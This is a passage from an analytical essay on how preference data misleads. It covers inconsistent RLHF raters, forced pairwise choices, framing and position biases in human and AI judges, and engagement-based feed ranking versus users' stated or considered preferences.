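Dropping the inconsistent raters is an obvious remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. In their appendix, they simulate panels of five raters. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict on 17 requests, compared with 11 for panels drawn only from the less consistent half. The appendix does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Since both halves produced reversals, a random half might have produced some too.

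The measure of consistency is also indirect. Ghafouri and colleagues divide the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected if they picked the same number of her scores at random:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / variance in random groups of her scores.

Suppose someone scores five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from trivial to grave, and spreads her scores just as widely on other themes. Her ratio is about 1, as we would expect if she had answered at random. Someone who gives every privacy request 90 and whose scores vary between themes looks very consistent, though she may have ignored the differences between the requests.

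Raters with below-median inconsistency scored requests 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the other raters. Careful thought may make people stricter, in which case removing the less consistent raters would leave ratings that are a better guide to what everyone would say on reflection. Alternatively, people with strict views may look consistent because they give high scores throughout a theme. Removing the less consistent raters would then remove a more permissive opinion.

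Filtering out inconsistent raters creates the same selection problem that Goldin and Reck found among employees who ignored a default. It gives the right verdict for the whole group only if the inconsistent raters would, on reflection, want what the consistent ones want. Suppose half the raters are consistent, and 60% of them call a request harmful. If only 30% of the others would call it harmful after careful thought, the true figure for all raters is 45%, and filtering has produced the wrong majority.

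Developers could test the assumption by randomly choosing some of the inconsistent raters and giving them more time, clearer criteria and both wordings side by side. If their scores became stable and rose to match those of the consistent raters, the result would support filtering. If their scores became stable but stayed lower, filtering would be discarding a real point of view. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) suggests that records of how people read could also help, since very fast reading may indicate carelessness and rereading may indicate doubt. Developers could also train one model on all the ratings and another on the filtered ones, then see which better predicts the removed raters' considered judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a trained model, and say the question remains open.

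Whether filtering is legitimate also depends on whose preferences the developer wants. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI screened raters for its InstructGPT model partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft minimum of 75%. This makes sense if raters are supposed to apply the researchers' judgement to more cases, as OpenAI said they were, but if they are supposed to provide evidence of what the public wants, the screening removes people who disagree with the researchers.

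### What a forced choice hides

A rater with firm values may still be unable to choose because those values conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026) illustrate this in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* with a program that decides which of two groups a runaway trolley will spare. A woman wants the program to save as many people as possible, protect her family, and avoid disproportionately harming any protected group.

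In their model, each priority has a weight, and the woman adds up the case for each option separately. Call the totals *s*₁ and *s*₂. She is indifferent if *s*₁ + *s*₂ is small, because nothing she cares about is at stake. She is conflicted if a lot is at stake but the totals are close:

|*s*₁ − *s*₂| < *t* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂).

Suppose numbers have a weight of 0.5 and family has a weight of 0.4, *t* is 0.25, and a combined total below 0.25 counts as indifference.

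| Choice of whom or what to spare | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Her state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers or one stranger | 0.5 | 0 | Decided |
| 1,000 strangers or her mother | 0.5 | 0.4 | Conflicted |
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

If she has to answer anyway, the usual formula uses only the difference between the totals. In the choice involving her mother, that difference is 0.1. It would also be 0.1 if a single trivial consideration favoured one option and nothing favoured the other. The formula therefore treats an agonising choice and a trivial one as the same mild preference.

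Some evidence suggests that people experience such difficulty. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision in at least one choice, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard.

Flanigan and Si then simulated people choosing among candidates with five known features, and varied how these people answered when undecided. The program that learned from the answers assumed they followed the usual formula. The table shows the learned rule's loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst available choices.

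| How an undecided person answers | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important relevant priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, but a rule that allocates kidneys could make a serious mistake in an unusual case.

Letting people say they were undecided made learning much faster. At intermediate levels of indecision, the program needed about 25 questions to bring the error in its estimated weights below 0.05, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. After 100 questions the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people had to choose and their answers fitted the formula perfectly, and 0.34 when the program dropped the questions people could not answer. An "undecided" answer helps because it shows that the considerations on each side are nearly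 balanced or barely matter. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent added almost nothing.

These gains come from simulated people who reported their indecision accurately, apart from random noise. Real raters might say "undecided" to save effort. The program also selected each question for how informative the answer was expected to be, and Flanigan and Si note that the benefit may be smaller with randomly chosen questions.

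### Values about a whole rule

The woman's concern for proportionality raises a different problem, because whom the trolley should spare in one case depends on what the program does in the others. Suppose there are only two cases, equally common, and in each the program must spare a person from group G or a person from group H. She wants each group to suffer half the harm. Flanigan and Si's formula for proportionality then gives

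score = −(G's share of the harm − ½)² − (H's share of the harm − ½)².

Sparing a different group in each case scores 0, while sparing the same group both times scores −½. When she is asked about the first case alone, she doesn't know which group the program will spare in the second. If it will spare G, then sparing H in the first case scores ½ more than sparing G. If it will spare H, then sparing G in the first case scores ½ more. Since she doesn't know which it will be, the two considerations cancel out, and proportionality gives her no reason to pick either group.

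Her answers then depend only on her other priorities, however little they matter to her. Suppose all her relatives belong to G, and she gives proportionality a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1. She says "spare G" both times, and the program learns to always spare G. If we rescale each priority to run from 0 to 1, this rule scores 0.1 by her own weights, and an even split scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out exactly in this way, no amount of case-by-case data can reveal its weight.

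A slight imbalance can be just as misleading. Suppose she doesn't care about family but wants 55% of those spared to come from G. Switching to an even split gains 0.6 if the current rule always spares H, and 0.4 if it always spares G. If she averages over both possibilities, she leans towards G in each case. The program again learns to always spare G, even though she wants a nearly even split.

Allowing "undecided" as an answer would not fix this, because she can answer each question without hesitation. The developer has to ask about the rule as a whole, for instance by showing her how much harm each group would suffer under it. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities and using those to interpret their choices, but leave the details to future work. Their theory covers chatbots in principle. A rater might want a chatbot to treat political parties even-handedly across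 thousands of conversations, and the developer would learn little about that from her choice between two answers about one party.

### Comparing the remedies

Showing answers to raters in random order takes almost no effort and should be standard, but it works only for features that a developer can change without changing the answer itself, such as its position. It doesn't work for length, because shortening an answer changes its content.

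Asking raters to judge the same item more than once reveals unstable ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 job. But repeats don't detect a rater's consistent bias, such as always favouring longer answers. They also don't detect that two raters understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Order effects are hard to test this way because raters might remember their earlier judgements. *FiRE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate translations, did not reverse the order for human raters for this reason.

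Statistical controls can correct for a consistent preference for length or style. An analyst estimates how much length affects an answer's chance of being chosen, then compares answers as if they were equally long. This works if the extra words are padding, but if they include a warning that the shorter answer omits, the control may remove credit the longer answer deserves. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, notes that length and content vary together in its data, so its results cannot isolate the effect of wordiness.

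Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version always loses. This reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and halved the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version. The models' general performance stayed about the same. The improvement is modest, and the method builds in the developer's view of what should lose. That view is easy to defend for empty jargon but harder to defend for lists, which the human judges also tended to prefer.

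### AI judges have framing effects too

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to rate answers. An AI judge does not get tired, and a developer can show it the same pair in both orders without it remembering the first showing. But its verdicts can depend heavily on the order. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the answers were swapped, and on average they favoured the answer that came first. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI raters tended to favour the second answer. They agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred came first, and 69.3% when it came second. Developers therefore can't apply the same correction to every judge.

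Showing a judge each pair in both orders removes the advantage of either position, but the verdicts provide less information than their number suggests. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order alone decided a median of 40% of items, ranging from 8% to 84% across runs. The verdicts on those items split evenly between the two options, which pulls the overall result towards 50%.

The wording of the instructions matters as well. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 AI judges 880 items, each with two differently worded versions of the same instruction. It also measured how often each judge gave the same answer when the wording didn't change, the comparison missing from PluriHarms. Rewording made the judges less consistent on all four kinds of task, and on two of them the effect passed the researchers' threshold for practical importance. In a much smaller test of ten questions, *The Coin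 Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a new wording could reverse the majority verdict over repeated trials.

Describing the facts differently can have a larger effect. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave AI models moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas, then retold each one to emphasize different values, time horizons or vivid details. The models changed their decision 28.6% of the time on average. In the three small models they tested most closely, emphasizing different values changed 36–47% of decisions, compared with 18–22% for a neutral paraphrase. Emphasizing vivid details changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did.

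Hwang and colleagues always slanted the new version towards the option the model had rejected, which makes a reversal more likely than a random change of emphasis. Some versions may have changed more than the emphasis. One turned a post with "harmful ideology" into a contested idea that opens a debate, and a reader could reasonably respond differently to the two. The models were making decisions, not rating answers, so these percentages do not show how often an AI judge would change its ratings.

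AI judges also have consistent preferences that differ from people's. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared three models with human raters on 27,734 pairs of answers and found about 70% agreement. The models were more likely than people to favour concrete, measurable advice over flexibility and uncertainty. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, preferred answers from OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Its agreement with Reddit users fell to about 30% on academic and legal questions. On academic questions, users tended to like short, informal replies, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. On legal questions, users tended to like advice to take matters into one's own hands, while GPT-5.1 preferred more cautious advice. Low agreement does not show which side judged better, since a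 popular comment can still be bad legal advice.

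## Clicks and viewing time as evidence of what users want

Raters know that someone will treat their answers as judgements. People scrolling through a feed are usually just reading or watching, but platforms also use what they do as evidence of what they want. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a post for at least two minutes.

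### The system that learns also sets the frame

A platform decides which post comes first, whether the next video plays automatically and when a notification arrives. Each of these can change what a user does without changing how good the content is for her. Suppose she likes videos A and B equally but is three times as likely to play whichever comes first. If the platform happens to put A first, A will get three times as many plays as B, and a system that ranks by plays will keep A first.

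Goldin and Reck's method doesn't work on clicks and viewing time, because it requires the frame a person faces to be unrelated to how she would choose. A platform breaks this condition on purpose when it gives the best position to the posts it expects her to click. It could restore the condition by randomly shuffling some feeds, but that would only remove the effect of position, and wouldn't show whether she was glad to have watched what she clicked.

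### A user with two systems

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. Even a host who cares only about the guest can't tell from the empty bowl which is true.

In their model, a user sees one item after another. Her impulsive side, "system 1", reacts to the item in front of her. With probability *p*, it makes her continue to the next one, whatever she thinks of the visit as a whole. Otherwise her reflective side, "system 2", decides whether to stay. While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* to system 2 on average, and after each item she remains interested with probability *q*. For every item she views, she also gives up *W*, the value of what she could have been doing instead.

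Her interest therefore lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, system 1 keeps her for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which cost her time and give her nothing. This gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

System 2 foresees all this, and she stays away if the value of a visit is negative.

The table applies the formulas to some invented feeds, with *W* set to 1.

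| Feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Interests her for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.90 | 3 | 14 | 16 |
| Much more compulsive | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3 | 29 | 1 |
| Slower to get to the point | 0 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 20 | 10 |

The platform can observe how many items she views but not their value to her. The second and third feeds both raise her viewing from 10 items to 14, so an experiment that measured only viewing would score them equally, although one makes her better off and the other worse off. The last feed harms her even though she isn't impulsive. It resembles a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

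Return visits would not reveal the problem until late. She keeps coming back to the fourth feed because a visit is still worth slightly more than zero to her. If *p* rises to 0.96, the value falls to −4 and she quits. Engagement would climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only *p* varies, the feed that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

In the model, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the user's benefit if no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable. Compulsive content may also be more enjoyable, in which case a little more of it can help the user. The model counts only system 2's valuation as the user's own, which anyone who trusted Norma's noon choice would dispute.

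### Comparing feeds with what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tests whether engagement and stated preferences diverge on a real platform. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed users both sets in mixed order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

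Overall, users rated tweets from the engagement ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement ranking also selected angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more tweets hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter had found in its own experiments that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. These results are good evidence that engagement is a misleading measure of what users say they want from political content, but they do not support the same claim about feeds in general.

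Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a later study in which Ziv Epstein and others surveyed 715 users of the same platform, now called X, about their personal values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in their algorithmic feed than posts that matched those values. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with content they disagree with. An angry reply counts as engagement even if its writer would rather not have seen the post.

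Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each user said she most wanted, out of the roughly 20 collected. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own political side. The researchers then added their own preference to the users' by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This reduced hostility to the other side as well, without showing users more of their own side. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might also find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

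### Paying for limits on one's own phone

People can also show what they want by restricting themselves. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment in which an app recorded how much about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and usually could not be lifted on the spot. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that constrained their use. Having the feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

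The researchers separately offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests using the apps is partly a habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model where a lapse of self-control today also strengthens tomorrow's habit. They estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of daily use, or 31%. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade, whereas the 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment. The participants had volunteered, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use. The researchers expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

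This is better evidence than a survey complaint because the participants gave up money and access. But they chose the limit in advance, so it does not prove that the extra minutes were a mistake.

Apps that people overuse can still be valuable to them. *Digital addiction* (2026), a later brief by the same researchers, estimates that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. Estimates of the benefit users get from individual platforms range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. The size of the problem also varies widely between people. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

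### Quick choices and considered ones

Behaviour may be better evidence of what people want when they think before acting. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an algorithm picks up more prejudice from hurried choices. In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers had randomly assigned the recommenders names that suggested their race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a fast-moving countdown, and others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

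Participants were more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points among those with more time and 3.1 points among those in a hurry. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices and tested both on the same people. The algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group about one position higher than other films, while the one trained on hurried choices ranked them 2.7 positions higher.

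A second experiment, with 753 white men, complicates this result. Their choices showed no clear favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller for those in a hurry (0.5 points against 0.8). Yet the algorithms ranked the men's own group higher, by 3.3 positions after training on hurried choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, so a tendency too faint to detect in individual choices can produce a visible difference in rank. This is plausible, but the experiment does not confirm that hurrying made the men themselves more biased.

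The researchers also examined two of Facebook's algorithms. One ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll past, and the other suggests new friends, whom people report choosing more carefully. Among 662 American users, posts from friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 positions higher than posts from other friends that the user had rated equally worth seeing. A smaller study in India found a similar gap between Hindus and Muslims. The researchers did not detect a gap in the friend suggestions in either country.

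The pattern fits their theory, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar each suggested friend was, so the friend comparison doesn't measure departures from what users wanted.

Biased ranking can also influence the data collected afterward. Among 104 American users, 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see came from their own racial group. The figure was 50.5% for the first ten posts Facebook showed them and 59.9% for the ten most recent posts they had reacted to or commented on. A system that learned from those reactions would use a sample more skewed toward users' own racial groups than their ratings were.

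### Surveys, controls and limits

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the simplest remedy is to survey users about how much they had wanted to watch. Users of the more compulsive feed in the table would report wanting 10 items and watching 14, while users of the feed that held their interest would report wanting all 14. A platform shouldn't simply minimize the gap between what users wanted and what they watched, though, because the gap also disappears when people stop visiting.

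Platforms cannot survey everyone about everything, so some train a model to predict the answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the trained model. Meta now uses the model's predictions as one input to its ranking. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ones fell 6.84%, and total engagement rose 5.2%.

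These results suggest that engagement and satisfaction can rise together, for example when a feed holds a user's interest for longer. However, users who answer a question between two videos are unlikely to think about it carefully, and a video that matches their interests perfectly can still keep them up too late.

The choice of question also matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, another study from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared that question with two others, which asked whether the video was worth the user's time and how likely she was to return for more posts like it. Answers to the question about returning correlated with the other two at only 0.63 and 0.58. The researchers favour it because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. But someone who regrets her habit may truthfully answer that she is very likely to return. If a platform picks its survey question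 by how well it predicts return visits, it may again mistake habit for what users want, which the survey was meant to prevent.

Users can also give instructions directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose how much weight their Twitter feeds should give to different values. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the engagement ranking, with an average correlation of 0.06 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Users could tell the two feeds apart, though less easily when they had combined several values. *Alexandria* (2025) offers 78 values to choose from. These controls let users disagree with what the platform has inferred, but people have to know which settings will give them what they want. A very different feed also isn't necessarily a better one.

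Time limits require less of the user, because she doesn't have to describe what she likes, but they are cruder. In the original feed in the table, her interest lasts 10 items on average but varies from visit to visit. A limit of 10 would do nothing on a day when she lost interest after three, and would cut her off on a day when she wanted 20.

Agan and colleagues propose two ways to correct the ranking. A platform could collect ratings for a small sample of posts, learn which kinds of post people click more than they value, and adjust the ranking of all similar posts. If people click on 30% of celebrity gossip but their ratings would justify only 20%, the platform would subtract 10 percentage points from its predicted click rate for gossip. Without ratings, it could compare a quick behaviour, such as lingering on a post, with a slower one, such as sharing an article after reading it, and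 extrapolate to what people would choose after full consideration. This second method assumes that the slower behaviour has less of the same bias. Sharing may also have a bias of its own, since people sometimes share things to impress their friends.

### Reasons to distrust stated preferences

Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Meta reweights the answers to correct for this, but it can only adjust for what it observes, such as age, region and past activity. If the most compulsive scrollers skip the survey because they want the next video, and their recorded traits don't distinguish them from other users, reweighting won't make up for their absence. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which reports on a workshop with people from seven major platforms, lists the quantity and quality of such data among the main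 barriers to using it.

People may also state the preferences they would like to have. A user might ask for documentaries and then never watch one. In the Facebook study, users may have overstated their interest in posts from friends of other races, which would make the ranking look more biased than it was. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race, and that the same tendency should have shown up in the friend suggestions. The second reply is weaker because people have much less reason to misreport how familiar a face is than how much they want to see a friend's post.

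Considered answers can also contain prejudices. Agan and colleagues found that engagement favoured people's own race or religion more than their stated preferences did. But the users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed asked for more content from their own political side. Slower thinking may reduce one kind of favouritism but not another.

Ranking by stated preferences can also be paternalistic. A nurse who comes home from a night shift may want silly videos, even if she told a survey on her day off that she valued serious journalism. Like Joe's regret about the cake, her answer may depend on when someone asks. A platform that removes the silly videos overrules what she wants when she is using it. Controls and limits she sets herself are easier to defend, particularly if she can change them later. A uniform daily cap would be harder to justify, since about 42% of the participants in the phone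 experiment did not want to change their phone use.

### When the feed changes what people want

So far, we have assumed that the user's preference stays fixed while her behaviour departs from it. If she keeps watching only because autoplay starts the next video, she should stop earlier once the platform turns autoplay off. But a feed may also change what she wants, and then she will not go back to her old choices when the platform restores the old settings.

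In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found evidence of lasting change. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Users who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, 40.9% of them had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switched users' party allegiance did not detectably change.

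Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The people who moved towards conservative positions had been using the chronological feed, which isn't X's default, so others might respond differently. The study also measured political attitudes, not enjoyment of the feed. But a platform treats the accounts a person follows as evidence of what she wants to see, and here X's own recommendations had influenced which accounts people followed.

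Goldin and Reck's method assumes that the frame does not change the underlying preference. If the feed does change it, correcting the user's clicks for impulsiveness would at best reveal what she wants now, which may differ from what she wanted before. Suppose she rates a feed of local news at 6 and a feed of political argument at 4. Two months of local news would leave her ratings unchanged, but two months of political argument would lead her to rate argument at 8 and local news at 3. A system trained to maximize her rating after two months would choose argument, getting an 8 instead of a 6 by changing her preferences. Better surveys would not settle which feed is better for her, because her earlier and later ratings favor different feeds and she may have answered honestly and thoughtfully both times.

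Someone therefore has to decide which preference counts. Using the earlier preference stops a platform from justifying its recommendations by the tastes they create, but it would also count against a music service that taught someone to love jazz. Using the later preference allows for learning, but lets the platform take credit for any change that users come to accept. Allcott and colleagues similarly argue that habits are not harmful in themselves and may reflect learning that benefits the user. A designer could instead ask how the change came about, and accept it if the user had learned something or would have agreed to it beforehand. That requires a view about which ways of changing someone are acceptable, which the designer cannot get from the user's clicks.

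A designer who chose to rely on users' earlier preference might still be unable to determine what it was. When the experiment on X began, 76% of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed. Past recommendations have also influenced whom people follow, so even the chronological feed is not a clean baseline.
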